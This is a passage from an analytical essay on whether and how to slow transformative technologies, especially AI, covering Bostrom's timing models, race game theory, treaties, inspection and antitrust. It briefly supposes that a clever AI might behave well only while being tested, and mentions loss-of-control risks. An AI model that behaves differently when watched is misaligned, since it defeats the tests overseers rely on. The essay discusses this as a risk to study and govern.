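Alexander gives several reasons not to wait much longer than Plan A does. Arms-control agreements tend to collapse, so the deal might not survive fifty years. A country that hid 1.5 per cent of its computing power might develop a dangerous AI after somewhat more than a decade. Chips and algorithms would keep improving until a small group could train such an AI with too little equipment for inspectors to find. The risks of nuclear war and engineered pandemics would also add up during the delay, and a safe AI might have reduced them. He concludes that the delay should last decades at most.

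If treaties can hold for only a few decades, they could not protect a long reflection lasting 10,000 years. Under Plan A, governments would get around this limit in about 2040 by giving aligned AIs the final say over matters such as nuclear weapons, while human leaders would continue to decide ordinary policy. Alexander thinks there would then be much less hurry, and he would let the AIs take until 2100 to make sure superintelligence was safe if they wanted that long.

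However, the handover might be as hard to reverse as anything on Ord's list, and it would come after only about ten years of preparation. It is also an example of MacAskill's paradox, since people would lock in a guardian to prevent something worse. A long reflection might follow, but it would depend on an AI to protect it, and that AI might not be trustworthy.

Some critics object that even the early steps need a "global panopticon". Alexander answers them in *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* by comparing the proposed rules with American regulation of drugs such as Xanax, where factories and pharmacies must register and accept inspections. He guesses that similar rules would raise the price of AI chips by a few per cent. This is a fair answer for chips, because few factories make them and the largest data centres are the size of small cities. It would not work nearly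 as well for a ban on editing emotions or embryos, because a clinic might do either in a single room.

### What would end the waiting

Other proposals would slow AI until a condition is met, with no set end date. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), calls for a halt to work that advances general AI but would let people keep using today's beneficial applications. MIRI would maintain the halt until development could proceed safely, which it says could take decades.

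*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) proposes a cap on the computing power used to train and run AI. Aguirre wants developers to avoid systems that combine high autonomy, broad generality and superhuman intelligence, and to build AI tools for medicine, science and education instead. He would allow more powerful systems only after people had the scientific understanding and the institutions to build them safely. Because he considers that step irreversible, he wants "humanity as a whole" to decide on it. Humanity has no established procedure for such a decision, so people would first have to agree on one.

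Nobody has a test for whether humanity has found the right values, whereas engineers can test whether an AI follows instructions, even if a clever one might behave well only during the test. Widespread agreement on values would be some evidence, but a society that had discouraged change for a thousand years might agree because it no longer produced people who objected. Stocker asks why humanity, if it could spend 10,000 years on a shared philosophical project, would ever want to stop.

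MacAskill's suggestion that new global arrangements be explicitly temporary would avoid some of this, because it would change what happens when people disagree. If 90 per cent of countries had to agree to end a ban on settling space, a little over 10 per cent could keep it forever, as Hanson fears. If 90 per cent instead had to agree to renew the ban every twenty years, the same small group could end it. That group might well include the countries most likely to win the race for space that followed.

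## The case against slowing new options

Opponents of pacing object first that some people would die during a delay who might have lived without it. Requiring countries to renew a ban every twenty years would make the delay less likely to last forever, but it would not prevent those deaths in the first twenty years. Opponents also suspect that people favour the present merely because they are used to it, and they point out that a world that stops developing keeps the dangers it already has. Many would rather trust millions of users than one regulator to judge an invention.

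### Deaths during a delay

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2026) puts the number of deaths at about 170,000 a day, or about 62 million a year. If AI-driven research produced treatments that averted one death in ten, delaying them by a year would result in about 6 million more deaths. This estimate is crude because it counts two extra years of life for an eighty-year-old the same as seventy extra years for a child. It also assumes that a one-year delay pushes the whole schedule back by a year.

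Bostrom applies this reasoning to superintelligence as a whole. He compares building it to risky surgery for a disease that would otherwise kill the patient, since everyone now alive will die without some radical advance in medicine. He counts only the effects on people who already exist, which philosophers call a person-affecting view. He also sets aside what he calls "arcane" considerations, including the moral status of digital minds. His calculation therefore covers life extension but not digital minds, which are among the new options that most worry supporters of pacing.

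His simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left. With it, medicine would hold everyone's yearly chance of dying at that of a healthy twenty-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the launch has a probability *x* of killing everyone, it raises life expectancy when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any risk below about 97 per cent. If superintelligence would add only twenty years to the average life, the limit falls to 33 per cent.

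A second model lets people wait while safety research reduces the risk. Call the yearly death rate before launch *m*₀ (1/40), the rate afterwards *m*₁ (1/1,400), and the rate at which research reduces the risk *r*. Waiting is worthwhile while the remaining risk is above (*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *r*). If research cuts the risk by 10 per cent a year, *r* is about 0.105 and the threshold is about 19 per cent. Starting from a 50 per cent risk, people should wait 9.4 years for it to fall that far, and then launch. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives these waits for other cases:

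| Yearly fall in risk | 5% risk at the start | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | none | none | none | 14.3 years |
| 10% | none | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Waits are longest when research moves at a moderate speed, because waiting achieves little when research is very slow, and people soon have most of the benefit when it is very fast.

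These results are more stable when safety improves quickly. If the starting risk is 50 per cent and falls by 10 per cent a year, the best wait stays between about 7 and 11 years when Bostrom values later years less, makes life after superintelligence twice as good, or allows for people's dislike of gambling with their lives. If the risk falls by only 1 per cent a year, the basic model favours launching at once, but valuing later years 3 per cent less per year produces a wait of 29 years. If life after superintelligence is also twice as good, the model again favours launching at once. When progress on safety is slow, the model's answer therefore depends heavily on how much one values the distant future.

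The model also overstates how many people would die during a short wait. A yearly death rate of 1 in 40 would mean about 200 million deaths a year in a world of 8.2 billion people, more than three times the real number. Even if people have 40 years left on average, far fewer than one in forty die in the next year, because most deaths come late in life. With a realistic death rate, the best waits would generally be longer than those in the table.

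### When Bostrom would pause

Bostrom favours a pause once developers have built artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human intellectual abilities, but before they deploy it widely. Until AGI is built, safety researchers have to guess what the system will be like. Once it exists, they can test it and use it to help with their work, so he expects a burst of safety progress that soon fades.

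In one scenario, AGI is five years away and the risk falls by 5 per cent a year until it arrives. The risk then falls at an annual rate of 70 per cent for about four months and 25 per cent for the next year, before the rate returns to 5 per cent. The best pause is about nine months if the risk is 20 per cent today, 1.3 years if it is 50 per cent, and five years if it is 95 per cent. In the model, it would often be best to speed up the years before AGI, if people could, to reach the period when risk falls faster. Bostrom uses the phrase "swift to harbor, slow to berth" to sum up this policy of reaching AGI quickly and then pausing.

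The order in which new options arrive could change this advice. Suppose people became confident that ordinary medicine would cut age-related decline by 90 per cent within five years. Bostrom thinks it might then make sense to wait fifty years before launching AGI, because most people now alive could expect to live to see it. Early life extension would therefore reduce the harm of delaying everything else, which gives even a committed supporter of pacing a reason to release it first.

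### Who counts in the sum

Counting only expected years of life can justify a launch that kills most people. Bostrom notes that the risk in his model can also stand for the share of humanity expected to die. A launch that was certain to kill 97 per cent of people and give the survivors 1,400 years each would then score 0.03 × 1,400, or 42 years per person. That is more than the 40 years people have now, so the launch would be the better choice under the simple model.

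In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström objects that people care about more than how long they live. He cares about future generations, and he suspects, without citing a survey, that most people would think it absurd to accept even a 1 per cent chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in exchange for living to 1,000. He also criticises Bostrom for not mentioning consent, and he would want a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone built superintelligence.

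A vote would be fairer than leaving the decision to a few companies, but people's interests would still conflict. As Bostrom points out, the old, the sick and the poor have more to gain from an early launch and less to lose. A healthy majority could vote for a delay so long that people who are already dying would not live to see the launch.

Bostrom told readers who raised similar objections in the comments on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that he would not endorse the person-affecting view all things considered. He regards it as one voice in a "moral parliament" and wanted to work out what it implies. Another commenter complained that the paper leaves out outcomes worse than death, such as living for 1,400 years in servitude to a few people who control an obedient superintelligence.

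In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom himself had reached nearly the opposite conclusion by counting future people. He calculated that cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth delaying the settlement of space by more than 10 million years. Settling later means that an enormous number of possible lives never happen, but the resources in space would last for billions of years, so even a long delay would waste only a small part of what extinction would.

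In *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating*, Matthew Barnett, who opposes slowing AI, calls that essay the intellectual foundation for treating AI differently from housing or medicine, where people weigh ordinary benefits and drawbacks. But counting future people does not justify waiting for perfect safety. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) weighs the danger of launching superintelligence against the other dangers that accumulate while humanity waits. Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity.

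Delay can also save more lives than it takes, even counting only people alive today. A catastrophe that killed everyone would cause 8.2 billion deaths, so a year's delay that caused 6 million deaths would save lives on balance if it lowered the chance of such a catastrophe by more than about 0.07 percentage points. This is a good argument for slowing dangerous AI, but it doesn't support holding back a safe cancer drug to give society time to get used to it.

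### The reversal test

Some resistance to new options may come from status quo bias, a preference for the existing state of affairs merely because it exists. In *The Reversal Test* (2006), Bostrom and Toby Ord describe an experiment in which some students received a mug and others a chocolate bar, and all could then trade. About 90 per cent kept what they had. Assuming the experimenters handed out the gifts without regard to taste, about half the students should have wanted to trade.

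Bostrom and Ord propose a way to detect status quo bias in policy arguments. Someone who thinks that increasing a quantity would be bad, and that decreasing it would be bad too, needs to explain why the present level happens to be about the best one. If they cannot, they should suspect this bias.

Their main example is human intelligence, but the same argument applies to lifespan. Suppose a critic opposes a treatment that would raise life expectancy from 80 to 120 because dictators would rule longer and young people would wait longer for good jobs. Lowering life expectancy to 60 would remove dictators sooner and open up jobs, yet hardly anyone would support it. The critic must therefore explain why 80 is better than either. Evolution did not select that figure for the good of modern societies, so it would be ideal only by chance, which is unlikely.

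A second version of the test addresses the worry that change itself is harmful. In an adaptation to lifespan, life expectancy is 80 and a virus would shorten lives by twenty years. Doctors prevent this with a permanent gene therapy that adds twenty. Later the virus dies out, and everyone can expect to live to 100. If nobody would want a drug to bring life expectancy back down to 80, it is hard to argue that 80 was better all along.

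The reversal test has less force against pacing than against a permanent ban. A person can agree that a lifespan of 120 years is better than one of 80 and still want governments to spend fifteen years changing pensions and writing term limits first. Bostrom and Ord accept that the burdens of a transition and the risk of unknown effects are legitimate reasons to prefer the present, and their test only requires people to state those reasons.

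Someone who fears progress at ten times the present rate would probably also dislike progress at a tenth of the present rate, and so needs to explain why today's rate should be about right. A supporter of pacing can reasonably answer that people think and argue at a fixed speed and have built their institutions around the current rate of change. This answer doesn't require today's rate to be ideal, and it would support some acceleration if institutions became faster too.

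The test barely applies to other options, such as creating digital minds. There may be none today, in which case nobody can ask whether the world would be better with fewer. Creating the first ones would be a change in kind rather than degree, and it might be impossible to reverse without killing them.

### The dangers of standing still

Pausing does not make existing technology safe. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), which models how an AI laboratory should time its work, separates the hazard of each step forward from the hazard of staying at the current stage. A pause removes the first hazard while it lasts, but the second continues. A month of delay is worthwhile only if what the laboratory learns reduces the risk of its later work by more than the extra month of exposure adds.

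The economist Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, extend this idea to civilisation in *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024). In their model, the yearly chance of catastrophe rises as technology advances and falls as people give up more consumption for safety. As people get richer, each extra purchase matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so they spend more on safety. The risk may therefore rise for a while and then fall.

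Developing faster can be safer if it shortens a dangerous period. Suppose, using invented figures, that humanity needs sixty more years of development before it is rich enough to be safe, and that each of those years carries a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe. The chance of a catastrophe before humanity reaches safety is then 45 per cent. If humanity develops twice as fast and the yearly risk at each stage stays the same, the dangerous period lasts thirty years and the chance falls to 26 per cent. If it stops halfway, the yearly risk stays at 1 per cent indefinitely, and a catastrophe eventually becomes almost certain.

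The result depends on the danger coming from time spent at each level of technology, as with nuclear arsenals that might be used in any year. If the danger came from the inventions themselves, each with a small chance of causing disaster on arrival, going faster would bring the same total risk sooner. It could also increase the total by leaving less time to check each invention. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that acceleration can raise risk when it is directly dangerous or when policy fails badly enough.

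Both exceptions could apply to AI. The argument concerns growth that speeds up all technology together, but AI might improve weapons sooner than defences. Safety policy also has to keep up with wealth. If a century of progress happened in a decade, people might be rich enough to want much more safety years before their legislatures arranged it.

Bostrom describes other ways a pause could do harm. It might cause a recession, and people who no longer expected growth might fight harder over what they had. A short pause might also become permanent without anyone intending it. If the people in charge are always fairly young and healthy, each group in turn has its own reasons to wait another few decades. Hanson had a similar fear about the long reflection, but in Bostrom's scenario the pause can last even if nobody comes to love it, because people keep postponing its end.

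These warnings apply mainly to broad slowdowns. A ban on sending probes to other stars would barely affect the present economy, and a limit on emotional editing wouldn't stop anyone from building better defences against pandemics. Even the AI Futures Project's Plan A allows for very fast economic growth. Someone can accept all of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's argument and still support holding back a few chosen options.

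### Leaving the choice to users

A regulator or treaty body would have to choose those few options, and some opponents doubt that it would choose well. Adam Thierer, an American policy analyst, gave this view its usual name in *Permissionless Innovation* (2014). He argues that people should be free to try new technologies by default and that society should deal with most problems as they arise. In his view, regulators who act on imagined worst cases will also prevent the best outcomes. His favourite example is the commercial internet, which grew quickly in the United States partly because nobody needed a licence to start a website.

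One reason to let people choose for themselves is that the relevant knowledge is spread among them. A woman still disabled by grief ten years after her child's death knows things about the value of emotional editing that no regulator can learn from a form. A regulator has to write one rule for both her and a man who wants to feel better after a bad week. Users can also try many approaches at once and copy whatever works, and people can learn things from wider use that they could not learn by waiting.

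Officials also have an incentive to wait too long, because they are blamed more for approving a harmful treatment than for delaying a good one. The victims of a harmful treatment appear on television, whereas thousands may die during a delay without anyone knowing which of them the treatment would have saved.

This argument is strongest when the person choosing bears the consequences, finds out about them fairly soon and can stop. Many transformative options fail at least one of those conditions. If parents edit their children to be obedient, it is the children who live with the edit. Choices can also put pressure on other people. If employers prefer workers who have removed their capacity for boredom, everyone else may have to do the same or lose their jobs, even if most would have preferred that nobody started.

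Thierer accepts stricter rules for harms that are probable, immediate, irreversible and catastrophic. Lock-in would be irreversible and could be catastrophic, but it would arrive slowly and nobody can show in advance that it is probable. Much therefore depends on the burden of proof, which Thierer puts on those who want to restrict an option and a reversibility requirement puts on those who want to introduce one. Thierer's rule is clearly better for a website. But for a genetic edit that parents could make to every later generation, critics would need evidence that would exist only once it was too late to use.

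### Stricter rules for AI, faster approval for medicine

In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Dario Amodei accepts much of this case for medicine but rejects it for AI itself. He is the chief executive of Anthropic, which would have to obey the rules he proposes and would profit from the science he wants to speed up.

Amodei wants the most capable AI models to be regulated like aircraft. Independent testers would have to examine any model trained with more than a set amount of computing power. They would look for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. A government could block a model that failed, with safeguards to stop officials from favouring particular companies. Amodei grants that regulators often lack the information they need, and he says Anthropic supported only transparency rules while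 the risks were still vague. He now thinks the risks are clear enough for binding rules, and that much stricter rules may be necessary later.

Amodei has the opposite worry about the inventions that AI makes possible. He expects so many new treatments that they would overwhelm agencies designed for a slower age. A drug typically takes seven to eight years to get through the regulatory process in the United States or Europe. He wants agencies to decide now what evidence they would need before accepting AI simulations in place of some animal tests and early experiments. Agencies might also rely more on surrogate endpoints, early signs such as a change in the blood that stand in for a result that takes years to appear. If new treatments could avert a tenth of all deaths, approving them two years sooner would save about 12 million lives, by the earlier calculation.

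This division fits the arguments better than a single speed for everything. The risk of extinction is the main reason to accept a harmful delay, and that risk comes far more from powerful AI and weapons than from cancer drugs. Most of the lives lost to delay are ones medicine could have saved. But the two categories are not fully separate, because a test that keeps a powerful model off the market also delays any medicines it would have led to.

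Amodei's plan also leaves out much of what supporters of pacing worry about. None of his four tests would block a model because it produced new options faster than people could judge them. Drug agencies ask whether a treatment is safe and effective for the patient, and a treatment for ageing could easily meet that standard and still make dictatorships last for centuries. Surrogate endpoints would help even less with harms that take decades to appear.

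## Why rivals find it hard to hold back

A country might have good reasons to hold an option back but release it anyway because it fears a rival will do so first. Many people who expect pacing to fail accept much of the case for it. They doubt that a company or country could hold back alone without falling too far behind, and they don't trust rivals to keep an agreement to hold back.

### A game with two players

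Suppose two countries have each developed a drug that improves concentration but might slowly change people's personalities. If both hold it back while they study it, each gets 3 points. If both release it, they run the same risk and neither gains an advantage, so each gets 1. If only one releases it, that country takes business from its rival and gets 4, while the rival gets 0.

| Payoff to A | B holds back | B releases |
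|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3 | 0 |
| A releases | 4 | 1 |

A gets one more point by releasing, whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both release and get 1 each, although both would prefer 3. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Promises don't help, because each country does better by breaking its promise whether or not the other keeps its own.

The sole releaser's payoff might fall from 4 to 2 if trading partners punished it with tariffs, or if the drug did harm that the releaser also suffered. If B holds back, A now does better to hold back too, scoring 3 instead of 2. If B releases, A still does better to release. This version is called a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only together and will settle for a hare if they doubt one another.

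A's choice now depends on what it expects B to do. If A thinks B will hold back with probability *p*, holding back is worth 3*p* on average and releasing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Holding back is better when *p* is above one half.

Penalties work only if someone notices the breach. If inspectors catch half of all secret releases, a 4-point penalty lowers the average payoff from a secret release by 2 points. Better inspection reduces the penalty needed and also raises *p*, because each country can see that the other is holding back. A heavier penalty makes trust less important. If it reduced the sole releaser's expected payoff to zero, A should hold back whenever *p* is above one quarter.

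The tariffs in this example stop working once both countries have released the drug, since neither can then punish the other. If an outside authority took 2 points from any country that released it, A would do better by holding back, whatever its rival did. A would get 3 rather than 2 if the rival also held back, and 0 rather than −1 if the rival released the drug.

All of this assumes that both countries are better off if both hold back. Someone who thinks a safe treatment for ageing should be released immediately would assign the highest payoff to joint release and so see no dilemma.

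### Whether AI development is a race

In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), Katja Grace argues that people too readily assume AI developers are in an ordinary arms race. In that game, a country uses up one unit to arm and takes ten from its rival if it alone arms, so arming is always better. In a "suicide race", another of the three games she compares, anyone who builds destroys everything, so building is never worthwhile, even if the rival is about to do it.

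In her third game, building has a 50 per cent chance of destroying everything. If the rival holds back, building now yields −1 on average and holding back yields 0. If the rival builds, building yields −6 and holding back yields −10. Each player therefore does best by doing whatever the other does, as in the stag hunt.

With Grace's payoffs, building against a patient rival is worthwhile only if the chance of destruction is below 45 per cent. She concedes that her numbers are made up and that extinction would be far worse than a loss of ten units. If the loss were 1,000 units, the limit would fall below 1 per cent.

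Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but is writing in a personal capacity, reaches a similar conclusion in the tenth essay of his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?* (March 2026). He imagines a country that puts the risk of extinction at 50 per cent if it builds superintelligence first and 60 per cent if its competitor does. If the competitor is rushing, the country has a strong case for rushing too. But if the risk would be only 10 per cent with neither rushing, then rushing alone would raise it by 40 percentage points.

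A country would accept that only if it thought a world led by its competitor would be little better than extinction. Say extinction is worth 0, a world the country leads is worth 1, and joint restraint leads to an outcome valued halfway between a world the country leads and one its competitor leads. With Carlsmith's risks, rushing against a patient competitor is the better choice only if the competitor's world is worth less than about 0.11.

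Carlsmith argues that assuming the worst can bring it about, since a country that is sure its rival will defect has every reason to defect first. He doesn't claim that the real incentives favour restraint. Some governments or companies may not believe in the danger at all. They would rush no matter what others did, and wouldn't want an agreement even if everyone else kept it.

People can also race when racing doesn't serve them. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, imagines cities hauling wooden horses through their gates, each afraid that an enemy will get the treasure first. Nobody knows whether the horses contain treasure or soldiers, and the other cities' haste is no evidence that the horses are safe. An article in Lawfare adds that the race metaphor implies a finish line and leads people to treat the modest benefits of American superiority in AI as reasons to skip the usual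 weighing of drawbacks.

Grace is right that countries' rushing does not prove they have an incentive to rush. But in a stag hunt, the best response to a rival who is rushing is to rush too, even if the rival is mistaken. Her argument is better evidence that persuasion could work than that a country should hold back before it has persuaded anyone.

It also relies on a danger that the AI's builder would share. But a country that sold emotional editing would not risk its own destruction. For options like this, somebody would have to impose a penalty to take the place of the risk of extinction in Grace's and Carlsmith's examples.

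### Firms, states and individuals

A company that holds back loses revenue, and its customers can move to a competitor the same day. Investors add to the pressure. Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both filed confidentially for stock-market listings in the summer of 2026, at valuations of $1 trillion or more. Some researchers might leave a company that stopped working at the frontier, but senior employees of several laboratories signed a July 2026 statement asking governments to support a slowdown. The signers acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development, as quoted in The Korea Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026).

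Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, responded to calls for a slowdown by saying that companies already have strong reasons to correct their models, because consumers will never buy a dangerous product. This is a good answer for faults that customers notice, but not for an emotional edit that leaves them unable to feel regret.

Competitive pressure makes it hardest for firms to pace development, because each company largely sets its own speed. Pacing release can be easier if a regulator makes every seller in a market wait for approval. For example, a drug company earns nothing from a medicine during its trials, but competitors can't take its customers by selling an untested version.

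Governments worry about military as well as commercial competition. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the US Secretary of War, announced a strategy to "accelerate America's military AI dominance", which the Kroc Institute for International Peace Studies criticises as costly and says could make later conflicts more likely. President Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* describes how such competition reinforces itself through the "security dilemma", in which other countries see one country's defensive step as aggression.

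States therefore have more to lose from pacing development than from most limits on release. More capable AI could improve weapons, intelligence work and industry together, whereas delaying emotional editing by ten years would do little military harm unless an edit made soldiers fearless. Governments may also find it easier to agree on how to use AI than on how fast to build it. Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in November that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. That agreement, reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), does not limit how capable the AI becomes.

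Individuals have little influence on the speed of development, beyond wanting better products, but they have a large influence on release. Suppose the concentration drug goes on sale and most applicants to a medical school take it. An applicant who would rather not take it now faces the first version of the game. If every applicant takes the drug, the school still admits the same number of students, and all the applicants bear the side effects. Life extension creates less of this pressure, because a person who gains thirty years keeps them even if everybody else gains thirty too.

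Countries have sometimes held back despite competition. Grace notes that they have barely pursued the genetic manipulation of humans, although it might make them more competitive and they have no explicit agreement to hold back. China even imprisoned a man who edited the genes of babies. Grace takes cases like this as evidence that economic forces are weaker than people think. But gene editing is a fairly easy test of restraint, because an edited baby would not join the workforce for about twenty years. A government that allowed the practice would face the political backlash long before it saw any advantage. Governments would be more tempted by an enhancement that worked quickly, such as a pill that took effect within an hour.

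### One permissive country

A single permissive country can undermine a ban on release. If 200 countries each had a 98 per cent chance of keeping a ban, and each decided independently, the chance of all 200 keeping it would be about 2 per cent. Clinics in a country without the ban could treat visitors from everywhere else, who would take the change home.

How much one permissive country weakens bans elsewhere depends on the option. Travel and high prices would keep most people away from a foreign clinic, so a ban might still delay widespread use by years. Grace criticises treating a regulation as worthless if it won't stop every dangerous project. But for digital minds and settlement probes, one permissive country may be enough to make bans elsewhere ineffective.

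Advanced AI is harder to move to a permissive country because its developers need enormous numbers of chips. Once they have trained a model, though, people anywhere may be able to use it over the internet. Even if a government had banned a treatment, its citizens could then get the recipe from an AI abroad.

### A verified treaty

A treaty could supply the inspections and penalties that turn the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. For AI development, Carlsmith thinks inspectors could focus on chips and data centres, as they would under Plan A. If a country threw the inspectors out, others might threaten to attack its data centres. He suggests that countries could deliberately build data centres in vulnerable places to make the threat credible. The threat would give every country a reason to comply, but it would risk war if one didn't.

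Algorithms are much harder to inspect than buildings. Carlsmith cites an estimate that better algorithms halve the computing power needed for a given level of AI performance about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to fourteen months. At that rate, if leading developers paused, a secret project with a tenth of their computing power would catch up in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth would catch up in about four and a half.

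These times are much shorter than the decade or more that Alexander expects a secret project to need under Plan A. Carlsmith expects a pause to slow research on algorithms, which would bring the estimates closer together, but he adds that AI researchers could speed that research up. Governments would need frighteningly extensive surveillance to rule out secret projects altogether. Carlsmith thinks a large coalition could still be reasonably confident of preventing the most dangerous AI for at least a few years, but he is much less hopeful about decades.

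A treaty that let development continue in steps would also have to protect secrets. Within one country, an agency can study a company's methods and approve its next model without telling competitors how it works. An international agency would employ people from rival countries, so the leading country would expect its methods to leak, perhaps to a secret project. That country could instead share its methods openly and give up much of its lead, or accept a halt with no procedure for resuming development. Carlsmith takes seriously the objection that democracies might lose ground this way to authoritarian governments, which could use AI to make their own power permanent.

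The first difficulty is getting both great powers to want a treaty. Grace observed that if only fear of China kept the United States from slowing down, China could propose that they slow down together. Xi went part of the way in November when he called for the two countries to coordinate on AI's safety risks, according to the Chinese state newspaper Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), though the article mentions no slowdown. Three days earlier, the US Commerce Department had issued new restrictions on remote access to advanced chips. At the summit, Trump said the United States opposed any "globalist" regulation of AI, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*.

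### A leader that spends its lead

A company or country that is well ahead can slow down without anyone's permission, which Carlsmith calls "burning a lead". With a nine-month lead, it can spend nine months on safety before its rivals catch up. Companies sometimes hold back on their own. *Anthropic, OpenAI Step Up Push For Stricter AI Safety Rules* (Grande, 2026) reports that the heads of both companies cited recent pauses at their companies when they renewed their calls for stricter rules.

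The time is limited, and companies may race harder to build a lead that they plan to use for slowing down later. People would also learn much less in nine months about a slow-acting treatment than about a new AI model.

A cautious developer could instead drop out of the race and put everything into safety. Grace gives an example in which this is the best choice even on selfish grounds. The rival puts everything into speed, and unaligned AI has a 7 per cent chance of causing doom and a further 7 per cent chance of locking in a mediocre future. Dropping out cuts the developer's chance of finishing first from 50 per cent to zero. But half of its safety work also protects the rival's AI, and in Grace's model this is worth more than the lost chance of winning. The result depends on the rival using the research, and a rival that puts everything into speed might not do so.

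### Exemptions from antitrust law

Companies could avoid losing ground to one another by slowing down together, but in the United States this might be illegal. The Sherman Act restricts agreements between competitors. According to *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight, opponents could describe a joint slowdown as an agreement to restrict output or slow innovation. Existing exemptions for joint research give only partial protection.

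Four paying customers have already sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on these grounds. The customers don't object to one company slowing down on its own. The Indian Express' *Sued for seeking ‘safer AI’* uses the example of four carmakers to explain the difference. Each carmaker is allowed to decide separately to add a safety feature before building its next car, but the four are not allowed to agree that none of them will build a faster one.

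Koenig (2026) reports in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* that AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption. The term "moat-digging" comes from Andrew Ferguson, the chair of the Federal Trade Commission, who suspects that established companies want protection from new ones. The French company Mistral has made a similar charge. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse.

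The suspicion has some precedent. Clubic reports that the European Commission fined carmakers about $1 billion because, after working together on cleaner exhausts, they agreed not to do better than the law required.

Several current and former officials think companies can already cooperate on safety without an antitrust exemption, according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*. Their model is 2014 guidance that lets firms share information about cyberattacks. But sharing a warning is very different from agreeing on a release date, and the guidance doesn't settle whether competitors may coordinate the pace of development. Contributors to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) were still debating that question in November.

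Even if a generous exemption let companies lawfully promise to slow down, each would still gain by cheating unless the agreement came with inspections and penalties. The exemption would also do nothing about rivals abroad. Carlsmith is more hopeful about ordinary regulation within a country. A law that required every developer to prove its next model safe would slow them all without a private agreement, and they could still compete in everything else.

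### A single dominant authority

Rivals would not need to trust each other if an authority were strong enough to punish anyone who released a forbidden option. That authority might be a world body, or one country or alliance with overwhelming military power. In 2024 Amodei proposed that a coalition of democracies use AI to gain such an advantage, then offer other countries a share of the benefits if they supported its strategy. A coalition following this kind of plan would have to race for the advantage before it could make anyone slow down.

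Carlsmith's biggest worry about restraint is that it could concentrate power. He sees less danger in regulation within one country, where the regulator can be separate from the industry. The agency that approves aircraft, for example, doesn't build or own them. No neutral party has that role between countries, so whoever decided which AI systems the world could build might also control the most powerful ones. Unrestrained AI development could also concentrate power in a company or a government, and he doesn't try to settle which danger is greater.

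Carlsmith suggests splitting oversight between independent bodies and setting a date when their powers expire. These safeguards would help while several countries were strong enough to insist on them. If one authority had gained military supremacy, nobody else could make it step down when the date arrived.

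## When waiting is worth its cost

A government that could enforce a delay would still have to decide whether it was worthwhile. That depends largely on whether people would learn enough while waiting to make up for the benefits they lost. Economists have studied this kind of choice since the 1970s, at first to decide when to clear an irreplaceable forest. They can use their methods to work out how much people would need to learn during a delay to justify it, but not whether a particular option is safe.

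### A worked example

Suppose the concentration drug discussed earlier has a 0.8 probability of being safe. If it is safe, a country that adopts it gains 10 points in each of two periods of perhaps ten years. Otherwise, the drug slowly damages people's personalities, and the country loses 30 points in each period. Points count equally in both periods. Anyone who starts taking the drug becomes dependent on it, so adoption is permanent.

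One period of use is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30, or 2 points on average. The country's choices then compare as follows:

| Policy | First period | Second period | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopt at once and for good | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Wait, and the truth emerges | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Wait, and nothing emerges | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Adopt at once, with the power to undo it | 2 | 8 | 10 |
| Trial at one-tenth scale that reveals the truth | 0.2 | 7.4 | 7.6 |

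A moratorium gives up the 2 points that the drug would bring on average in the first period. If people learn during the moratorium whether the drug is safe, perhaps from animal studies, the country adopts it only if it is safe and gets an average of 0.8 × 10, or 8 points. If they learn nothing, the country faces the same gamble with one period left and gets an average of 2. Compared with adopting the drug immediately, the moratorium therefore gains 4 points or loses 2, depending on what people learn during it.

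Now suppose that people can give up the drug without lasting effects, and that a period of use shows whether it is harmful. The country gains an average of 2 points by adopting it immediately and another 8 by continuing only if it proves safe. The total of 10 is better than waiting, despite a one in five chance of a very bad first period. This is a reason to make options reversible where possible, but a weaker reason to require that every option be reversible. If nobody could ever make the drug reversible, that requirement would forbid it even after it had proved safe, and the country would get nothing instead of 8.

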